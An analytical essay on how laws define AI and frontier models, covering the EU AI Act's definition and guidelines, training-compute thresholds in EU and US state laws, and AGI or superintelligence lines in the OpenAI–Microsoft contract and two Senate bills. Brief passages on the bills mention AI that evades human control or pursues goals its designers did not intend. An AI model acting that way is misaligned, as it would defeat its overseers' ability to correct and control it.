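| Element of Article 3(1) | How the Commission explains it | What it keeps out |
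|---|---|---|
| "machine-based system" | Any hardware and software, including quantum computers and even living tissue that computes | No software at all |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Machines that people operate by hand throughout |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Learning while in use | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional |
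| "explicit or implicit objectives" | Goals that a developer encodes, or that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour | Very little |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Use of machine learning or of logic- and knowledge-based techniques | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Four broad kinds of output | Very little |
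| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | Effects on objects, or on data flows and other software | Very little |

Paragraph 18 of the guidelines sets a low bar for autonomy. If a person types in every input and the system generates an output by itself, the system has "some degree of independence of action", because nobody controlled the output by hand or specified it exactly. Even a pocket calculator meets this test. In Conventus Law's *EU – Guidance On "AI systems"*, the law firm Linklaters similarly objects that most programs run automatically once written, noting that its lawyers can type an article in Word without any help from Microsoft.

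Paragraph 20 still makes autonomy a necessary condition, whereas the OECD, in its 2023 text, mentions it only as a way in which AI systems differ. The EU also kept the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels", which the OECD had dropped as ambiguous. Neither sets a minimum level of autonomy, so an agent that works unattended for hours and a spam filter that sorts one email at a time both meet the condition. The Commission addresses the difference between them only later, as something for providers to consider when planning human oversight.

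That leaves inference to separate AI from other software. The OECD and the Commission explain the word differently. For the OECD, an image-recognition system infers during use, when it passes a picture's pixels through its network to reach a label. The Commission accepts this as part of the meaning, but in paragraph 29 it ties "infers how to generate outputs" to the building phase, when developers use AI techniques to give the system its way of producing outputs. On the Commission's reading, a regulator has to ask how developers built the system as well as what it does now.

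Recital 12 of the Act adds that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The phone company in the Bulgarian billing dispute might rely on this. If its software only multiplies minutes by a tariff that the company's staff set, the software isn't an AI system, and the customer loses his claim to an explanation under the Act.

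### What the Commission excludes

The recital also calls for distinguishing AI from "simpler traditional software", and the Commission tries to draw this distinction in paragraphs 41 to 51 of its guidelines. It reasonably excludes database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and charts of last month's sales, which follow fixed instructions or only describe data. The exclusions that involve machine learning are harder to justify.

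A weather forecast, for example, may use physics equations that take a long time to solve. Engineers can train a model to approximate the slowest parts, such as turbulence or the behaviour of droplets in clouds, and feed its estimates back into the equations. The Commission excludes such a system. It also excludes a satellite network that uses machine learning to predict traffic and divide bandwidth and power accordingly, if it performs about as well as established methods.

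Its reason, in paragraph 45, is that these systems adjust themselves to compute faster or more efficiently, and do not adjust their decision-making models "in an intelligent way". This is partly reasonable, because in the weather example the physics still produces the forecast and the trained model only saves time. But an error in the trained model affects the forecast like any other error. The test also depends on what the developer wanted the model for, which a regulator can't determine from the code. Linklaters objects to the weather exclusion on this ground, and adds that many AI tools only solve optimisation problems.

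Paragraph 41 gives the broader reason that such systems have a limited capacity to analyse patterns and "adjust autonomously their output". This reason does not seem decisive, because paragraph 23 says that a system needn't be able to learn after release to count as AI. A fixed image classifier adjusts nothing while in use, yet the Commission treats image classifiers as standard examples of AI.

A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average has technically learned from data, but the Commission excludes it "due to its performance", along with programs that predict a shop's daily sales from past averages. Leaving out these examples is harmless, but the rule behind them excludes every system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Suppose a company sells an elaborate neural network for screening job applicants that predicts their success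 no better than a simple average would. Read literally, the rule excludes the network because it works badly. Kazakhstan's requirement that results match those of humans has the same flaw.

### The chess program that searches

The Commission's chess example shows how hard its line is to apply. A classical chess program uses a method called minimax. It lists its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on for several turns. It scores the position at the end of each sequence with a formula that people wrote, which might give a queen nine points and a pawn one. It then works backwards, assuming the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move with the best guaranteed score.

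Paragraph 39 of the Commission's guidelines suggests that a minimax chess program is AI. The Commission lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques that let a system infer, and says that such systems can reason by operations such as "sorting, searching, matching, chaining". Minimax is a search method. Yet paragraph 48 gives a minimax chess program as an example of a classical heuristic, which falls outside the definition.

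The Commission excludes the chess program because it can assess positions "without requiring prior learning from data". But purely knowledge-based systems don't learn from data either. Paragraph 39 says they use knowledge encoded by experts "instead of learning from data", and its examples include early medical diagnosis programs, much like MYCIN. If not having learned is enough to exclude the chess program, it excludes the medical programs too.

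Asking who wrote the rules doesn't separate the two programs either. Recital 12 leaves out systems that run only on human rules, but doctors supplied the rules in the medical program just as chess players supplied the scoring formula in the chess program. A better distinction might be that the medical program draws conclusions about the world from facts about a patient, while the chess program only works through the consequences of a game's rules. That difference is real, but the Commission doesn't mention it, and it would fit poorly with paragraph 39, which counts searching as a way to reason.

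Excluding a chess program is harmless, but paragraph 48 excludes a type of technique that people can also use elsewhere. A hospital could use a handwritten scoring formula and a search to decide which patients get an operating theatre first. Its supplier could cite the chess program and argue that the software isn't AI. If the supplier then replaced the formula with one trained on past cases, the software would become an AI system, although patients might notice no change.

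### Whether old methods are safer

In February 2025, soon after the Commission first published the guidelines, the ICCL criticised, among other things, their treatment of logistic regression, a statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a case and turns the total into a probability. The ICCL argues that the guidelines exempt the method only when it aids optimisation, although paragraph 42, which lists it among traditional optimisation methods, could be misread as exempting every program that uses it. A program that uses logistic regression to assess who is eligible for public benefits has a decision-making model, so it falls within the definition of AI under the distinction the Commission draws in paragraph 45.

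This seems the better reading, and it matters because the Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. An agency that read paragraph 42 the other way could refuse benefits to thousands of people based on a statistical score and have no obligations to them under the high-risk rules.

The ICCL also found that paragraph 42 of the guidelines contradicts Recital 12. The recital says a system's capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", while paragraph 42 says the excluded optimisation methods have the capacity to infer but don't go beyond basic data processing. The recital is part of the Act, whereas the guidelines are not binding. The Commission still kept the sentence in paragraph 42 when it formally adopted the guidelines in July, along with the one that treats many years of use as a sign of basic processing.

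How dangerous a method is depends at least as much on what people use it for as on how well they understand it. Engineers have had decades to find out how an old method fails, and industries that rely on it may already have standards for checking it, so a regulator with few staff could reasonably look at newer methods first. But the formula behind a benefits decision may be familiar to statisticians and still be wrong about a particular applicant, who has never seen it. The same problem applies to "basic data processing", since a very simple calculation can stop someone's income.

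The Commission's main defence is close to Schuett's reading of the 2021 draft, that the definition matters little. Under paragraph 63, the "vast majority" of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Conventus Law article accepts much of this. It calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and expects the technology needed for the heavily regulated uses to be plainly AI in most cases. That may be true of face recognition, but it is less convincing for benefits and credit, where simple scoring methods are common and a supplier facing a large compliance bill would have good reason to argue that its product isn't AI.

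EU legislators have since treated a similar question differently. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, redefines a "safety component", one of the categories that can make a system high-risk. AI that serves only "performance optimisation" or convenience, with no bearing on safety, no longer counts as one. But a system does count if its failure "would endanger health and safety", whatever its purpose. The satellite exclusion in the guidelines has no such exception. If the network carried emergency calls, people could die if it failed, but a supplier could say that the software isn't an AI system and so the safety component rules don't apply.

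### Amendments and court cases

The Omnibus did not change Article 3(1). It changed only one of the Act's existing definitions, that of "safety component", and added two for smaller companies. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) identifies the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first set of formal amendments to the Act and reports that it took effect on 27 July 2026 and also postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

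Only the Court of Justice can interpret the definition with final authority, and the Sofia District Court has given it several chances to discuss the Act. The Bulgarian judges sent a second reference in the phone company's dispute in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it that December as "manifestly inadmissible", without interpreting the Act, because the judges had not given enough information about why they needed an answer (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II*, 2026).

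The insurers' case could be more useful. According to EU Law Radar, its first question concerns "a software program that generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", two descriptions that are not equivalent. If the accident software only applies equations of motion that programmers wrote, recital 12 suggests it is ordinary software. If it uses a trained model to speed up those equations, it resembles the weather example that the Commission excludes. The Court would then have to decide whether that exclusion is legally correct, unless it could answer the question about high-risk use without deciding what an AI system is.

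### The six test systems

The last column applies Article 3(1) as the Commission reads it.

| Test system | OECD, 2023 | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General model above 10^26 FLOP | Only inside a working system | Only inside a working system | Only inside a working system |
| 2. Tool-using agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Biological design model | Yes, once in a working program | Yes, once in a working program | Yes, once in a working program |
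| 4. Search program | Probably | AlphaZero yes, classical chess program doubtful | AlphaZero yes, classical chess program no |
| 5. Content-ranking system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Pocket calculator | Probably not | No | No |

All three texts define a system, so a general model doesn't qualify until somebody builds a product around it. The EU covers such models with separate rules for general-purpose AI.

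The agent easily meets these definitions. Its user sets it a task, which satisfies even the American phrase about human-defined objectives. But the spam filter meets them too, and none of these definitions gives a legislature a way to distinguish the two. Although autonomy is one of the most common elements in legal definitions of AI, including it here doesn't separate highly autonomous systems from the rest.

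A definition based on autonomy and inference covers the biological design model better than one based on human comparison. The model learned from data and its outputs can affect the physical world, so the South Korean argument about human abilities doesn't arise. The Commission gives drug discovery as an example of machine learning. The definition covers content ranking just as clearly, since the OECD mentions recommender systems as a kind of AI that keeps adapting after release.

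The three definitions treat a classical chess program differently. The program computes its move from the position on the board, which is probably enough to meet the OECD definition. The American text requires a system to turn its perceptions into models by automated analysis, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether searching through possible positions does that. The Commission excludes the program, for reasons that fit badly with its own list of techniques.

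A calculator passes the EU's test of autonomy, since it produces an answer without anyone working it out by hand. Only the inference requirement excludes it from the EU's definition of AI, because it follows rules people wrote and derives none of its own.

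## The case for counting training compute

Legislators who wanted to impose extra duties on only the most powerful models could not single them out with definitions based on human comparison or inference, so several used training compute instead. A developer can estimate this number before training begins, and outsiders can check it. Models trained with more compute have also historically been more capable.

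### How to work out the number

A simple formula gives a good estimate for a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

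Suppose a developer plans a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Then

C = 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is just under a threshold of 10^26. With 17 trillion tokens the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, and the model would be over it.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. If the trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters on each token, training it on the same 15 trillion tokens would take only about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

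The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the same formula. The Commission prefers compute to a count of parameters because compute also reflects the amount of training data. In its examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train on 3.3 trillion tokens, while one with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

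A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP might therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. This margin leaves room for honest disagreement about a model that close to the threshold, but little about one that is ten times over it.

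### A first filter

The most careful defence of these thresholds, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), treats compute as an "initial filter", an easy way to find the few models that deserve a closer look, and not as a measure of danger. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold would have to notify the government and test the model, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needs. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration is above a set level and does a full risk assessment only if it is. The EU requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users there.

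A company planning a training run that costs millions of dollars has to work out the compute in advance, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until the model exists. This timing is a large part of the argument for counting compute, since the company can then protect the model against theft from the start. Compute is also hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark without making it less capable, but cutting the compute normally does make it less capable. A cloud company can also confirm how many chips a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's data or the model's design.

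Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold leaves out most small developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the computation cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP model and about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP model. Few universities or start-ups could pay that. But the computation a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

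They admit that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk". More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, which tend to bring more risk. These correlations are imperfect, and risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. They conclude that most requirements in AI law shouldn't depend on compute. A hiring program, for example, can discriminate even if it took little compute to train.

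I think this defence deals well with over-inclusion, since the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to submit a notification and run some tests, which can then clear the model. It deals less well with under-inclusion, because nobody is required to test a model that the threshold wrongly excludes, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. The EU has partly addressed this. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

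### The rules and their present status

| Rule | Threshold | Does later fine-tuning count? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The order's threshold clause doesn't mention it | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Yes | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
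| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, images or video | Yes | Same dates; the guidelines themselves are not binding |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, plus general abilities | Yes | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Yes, as in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP, set by decree | Yes, the total is cumulative | In force since January 2026, with a one-year grace period |

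Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models above its compute thresholds, including how they protected the models from theft and what their safety tests found. By July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, so the order was aimed at future models. Researchers had estimated that one biological model was already above the lower threshold for such models. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether that lower threshold made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could also cover very many laboratories, and data quality matters much more to what these tools can do.

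The executive order's 10^26 figure outlasted the order. The Biden administration used it again in January 2025 in its AI Diffusion Framework, export controls that the Trump administration abandoned that May before companies had to comply. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies the figure only to models that are also trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The executive order's threshold had covered "any model" above 10^26.

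SB 53 uses training compute much as Heim and Koessler recommend, only to determine which models it covers. The law separately defines the catastrophic risks that developers must guard against, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).

New York's RAISE Act originally applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition would have been the stricter one, and would have become stricter still as compute prices fell. Lawmakers replaced this test with California's in amendments that the governor signed in March 2026. They also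 replaced a compute-based definition of "large frontier developer" with one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Congress had passed no comparable law by then, and Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes New York and California as creating a state-led approach.

### Counting what happens after the main training run

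Developers first pre-train a model on a huge amount of general data, then fine-tune it on smaller amounts to make it more useful. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance are based on pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total, and that measuring again for every fine-tuned version would be very burdensome. The 1% figure is now out of date for many leading models, because developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. A law that ignored this compute would miss a growing part of what makes these models capable.

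The EU counts nearly all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Safety testing and failed experiments don't count. Neither does the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a method in which one model learns from another's outputs. This exclusion could matter a lot, since a developer might use a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP to teach a smaller one that stays below that threshold but acquires many of the same abilities.

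A company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the EU's duties as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 9 × 10^25 model in the example above, that means more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $21 million at the 2024 prices. The Commission accepts that few modifications are likely to be this large at present. It reasons that so much extra training will probably change a model's risks significantly. That is fair, but a small amount of fine-tuning can change them too, for example by stopping a model from refusing dangerous requests.

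California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It's less clear how the laws apply when a small company fine-tunes another company's frontier model. The fine-tuned model's total is above 10^26 operations however little the small company added. But New York's law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" a frontier model, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and a court might hesitate to apply that phrase to a company that supplied a thousandth of the compute.

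### The EU's test for general-purpose models

A developer can't easily check whether a model has the "significant generality" that the AI Act requires of a general-purpose model, so the Commission's guidelines add a simpler test. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The Commission includes language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which makes a wide range of tasks possible.

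Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two versions, reports that the consultation draft had used 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its examples below 10^23 were research models from universities and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, had still identified at least 201 models above the new threshold.

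The Commission gives several examples of models that were trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, but are still not general-purpose. Models that only play chess or video games, or only model the weather, fail the test because they generate none of the listed outputs. A model that only transcribes speech passes the test because it produces text, but the Commission excludes it because it does just one kind of task. The Commission excludes a music generator for the same reason, even though it can sing lyrics. Conversely, a model below 10^23 FLOP can count as general-purpose if it is unusually general.

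The compute threshold therefore doesn't settle every case. In unusual cases, the developer still has to ask whether the model is general, which is the vague question the test was meant to replace. But most large language models are obviously general, and for them the test avoids a dispute over that question.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence and carry out its duties while the Commission decides. It can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still has risks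 that need continued assessment. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests three weeks later.

### Thresholds that move

A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep using more compute. In April 2025 there were about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that by the end of 2028 there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (90% range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 (45 to 148). They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated how much of it would go into training released models, and divided that among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

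They also tried a threshold that moves with the largest existing model and covers everything within a factor of ten of it. This gave a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. The fixed-threshold figure of 165 is a running total, so comparing it with these yearly counts overstates the difference. Their median figures imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, still three times as many as the moving threshold would cover.

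I put only moderate weight on the exact figures. Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range, but they had built the method on data that included those years. Their database also leaves out less notable models, so the true numbers may be higher. Neither problem affects the general trend.

A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but it can exempt a model that is as dangerous as ever. Suppose the largest model used 5 × 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is a tenth of that. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is covered. If a rival then trains one with 2 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 2 × 10^26 and the older model is no longer covered, although its capabilities haven't changed. Developers would also need to know how much compute their rivals had used, which companies often keep secret. Kumar and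 Manning suggest that a regulator could set the figure for three months at a time, so that everyone would at least know the current threshold.

Whether a legislature should prefer a moving threshold depends mostly on why it wants a threshold. If it worries that the newest models may have abilities nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train them. It should probably fall if the worry is a particular ability, such as helping someone build a weapon, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to produce that ability. Heim and Koessler add that the threshold could also rise if models of a certain size prove harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself.

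EU law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission says this level will change over time. But the training compute threshold of 10^25 stays fixed until the Commission amends it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission hadn't committed to one.

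### The six test systems

| Test system | EU general-purpose model | EU systemic risk | California and New York | Executive Order 14110, before its revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General model above 10^26 FLOP | Yes | Yes, unless the developer rebuts the presumption | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Tool-using agent | Its model, if above 10^23 | Its model, if above 10^25 | No | No |
| 3. Biological design model | No | No | No | Yes, if above 10^23 |
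| 4. Search program | No | No | No | No, unless its training used more than 10^26 |
| 5. Content-ranking system | No | No | No | No, unless its training used more than 10^26 |
| 6. Pocket calculator | No | No | No | No |

The general model is the case these rules were written for. All of them cover it even before anybody builds a product around it.

The main weakness of counting training compute is that the agent's scaffold adds nothing to the count, however much more the agent can do with it, because writing a scaffold involves no training. California and New York treat the agent's model as they would if it only answered questions in a chat window. The EU may cover the model through its lower thresholds, but the scaffold doesn't change the count there either.

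Only the executive order covered the biological design model, and only if its training used enough compute. A protein sequence is a string of letters, but it isn't language in the Commission's sense, and the model is too specialised for California's definition. Since January 2025, none of the thresholds in the table has been designed to cover it.

The content-ranking system falls outside the current rules because it isn't general, even if its training took a lot of compute. Training compute also doesn't measure how many people use the system. AlphaZero, like the Commission's chess example, is excluded because it isn't general. The classical chess program and the calculator have no training compute, so no training-compute threshold can cover them, however many positions the chess program searches during a game.

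## The case for a legal line at human-level AI or beyond

A compute threshold covers large training runs, whatever the resulting models can do. Some contracts and bills instead draw the line at a level of ability relative to humans. That level may be artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which exceeds humans. South Korea's and Vietnam's definitions also compare machines with people, but they cover small chatbots as well as the most powerful models, while a line at AGI or above would exclude the small chatbots.

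A legal line has to be more exact when crossing it has larger consequences. The bill-tracking site LegisTrack describes a proposal for an AGI Steering Committee in the US Defense Department, which would study where the technology is heading and how the armed forces might use it. The committee would report to Congress by January 2027 and close at the end of that year. Its members could disagree about what AGI is without much consequence, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft once had billions of dollars depending on the definition.

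### OpenAI's charter and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI promises that if another project that takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Governments publish wages for most occupations, which helps in measuring economically valuable work. But "most" economically valuable work could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and these might give different answers. Much paid work is also physical, so software that did every office job better than people might still fall short because it could not lift a patient or fix a pipe. The standard also changes as machines improve. Once software translates documents for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of the economy,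 and the work that machines can't yet do makes up a larger one.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft gave the term AGI legal force. Microsoft, which began investing in OpenAI in 2019, received a licence to its technology that excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board had the power to decide when AGI had arrived. The monkfrom.earth blog post *microsoft openai agi clause died* explains that after such a decision Microsoft would lose its licence and OpenAI would keep the technology. The board therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft to dispute it.

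Later versions of the clause relied less on the board's judgement. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test: OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit. This test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but it measures neither generality nor likeness to people. A narrow optimiser could pass by trading shares well enough, and cheap, similar products from competitors could keep a system from passing even if it was better than people at every job.

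From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies announced that the definition of AGI and the verification process were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that Microsoft would keep a licence through 2032, though no longer an exclusive one, and that OpenAI would pay it a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer who quotes both announcements on his blog, interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

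On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model called Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, and the payments would have ended if the panel agreed. Under the new terms, Brockman's remark did not affect what OpenAI owed.

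Two companies with expensive lawyers and close knowledge of the technology replaced AGI with dates as a trigger. This is only modest evidence that AGI is too vague for a contract, since they were renegotiating much else and may have wanted fixed dates for commercial reasons. But they also dropped the expert panel after six months, even though it was a sensible way to decide whether AGI had been reached.

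### Two attempts at measurement

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to make "human-level" more exact by proposing a scale that separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of tasks it can do.

| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software | A website where people do the tasks |
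| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammar checkers | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaZero | None |

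They count only cognitive tasks, which avoids the charter's problem with nursing and plumbing. They also treat autonomy as a separate scale, because people can use the same system as a tool they direct at each step or as an agent that works alone, and the risks differ.

A phrase like "match or exceed human performance" could refer to different levels of the scale unless the statute specifies which people it means. A system at level 2 beats half of the people who have a skill, and one at level 5 beats all of them. But the scale doesn't specify which tasks count or how many of them a system must master. Morris and colleagues left both questions to a future benchmark.

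*A Definition of AGI* (2025) fills that gap with a fixed list. Its many authors include the AI researchers Dan Hendrycks, Yoshua Bengio and Dawn Song, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *New AGI Definition and Senate Bill Would Establish Liability for AI Harms*. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They decide what that adult can do using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together across many people. For example, people who do well on one memory test usually do well on others, so the model treats memory as a broad ability.

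Hendrycks and his co-authors adapt this model into ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability's score is the total from several smaller tests. The ten points for mathematics, for instance, are split equally among arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. The AGI score is the total out of 100. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

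A total score can hide a serious weakness. A system with full marks on nine abilities and none for storing memories would score 90, and Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that it would have a kind of amnesia. A legislature could instead require a minimum score on every ability. But then one weak ability would exempt a system that was extremely capable at everything else, and a developer who wanted the exemption would have a reason not to fix the weakness.

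### Two definitions of superintelligence

Two bills in Congress would write a human comparison of this kind into federal law, and neither has passed. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the bill that is now S. 5493, which they summarised in a one-page document, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

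| | Hawley–Blumenthal (S. 2938) | Sanders–Casar (S. 5493) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Matches or exceeds people "across most domains or tasks" | Matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", in the sponsors' summary |
| Autonomy | Also required | Not required |
| Ability to modify itself | Also required | Not required, but a "precursor" |
| Power to disempower humanity | Not in the definition | Enough without human-level breadth |
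| Abilities not yet present | Count if someone could "easily" add them | Count in the same way towards human-level breadth |
| What superintelligence triggers | Study by the Department of Energy and advice to Congress | A permanent ban |
| Penalties | At least $1 million a day, for developers who break the bill's testing rules | Up to 20 years in prison, and a "corporate death penalty" |

The main difference is whether a system must have all of the listed traits or only one. S. 2938 requires a superintelligence to have all three: it can work autonomously and effectively "for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", it has human-level breadth, and it has the potential to change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control". The third trait is easier to meet than it looks, because a regulator would need to show only that the system might be able to change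 its own functions and that this might plausibly lead to a loss of control.

Very little in S. 2938 depends on whether a system is superintelligent. The bill applies to anyone who develops, owns or substantially modifies a system whose training used more than 10^26 operations. They would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, hand over the system's code, training data or model weights on request, and keep the system off the market until they complied. The department would then advise Congress on how close AI was to superintelligence and how to respond, with nationalisation among the options. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

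S. 2938's definition of AI is also in tension with its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario". The first covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD replaced in 2023. The second includes an AI system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". A developer could argue that a system pursuing its own goals no longer serves human-defined objectives, so it isn't AI under the bill and can't be out of control as the bill defines it.

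A court would probably reject this argument. The bill requires only that the technology "enables" software to work towards human-defined objectives, and a system with an unwanted goal would normally meet that requirement, as it would under the OECD's 2019 wording. The developer's reading would also leave the clause on unintended goals with almost nothing to cover, and courts try to avoid such readings. Still, the sponsors could remove the problem by copying the OECD's newer phrase, "explicit or implicit objectives".

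Published descriptions of S. 5493 differ on whether its definition of superintelligence includes AI that only matches human ability. Sanders and Casar's summary uses "match or exceed". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story based on an early copy of the bill, describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds", and adds that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses even AGI. If "match" is in the definition, the bill's ban on superintelligence also covers AGI.

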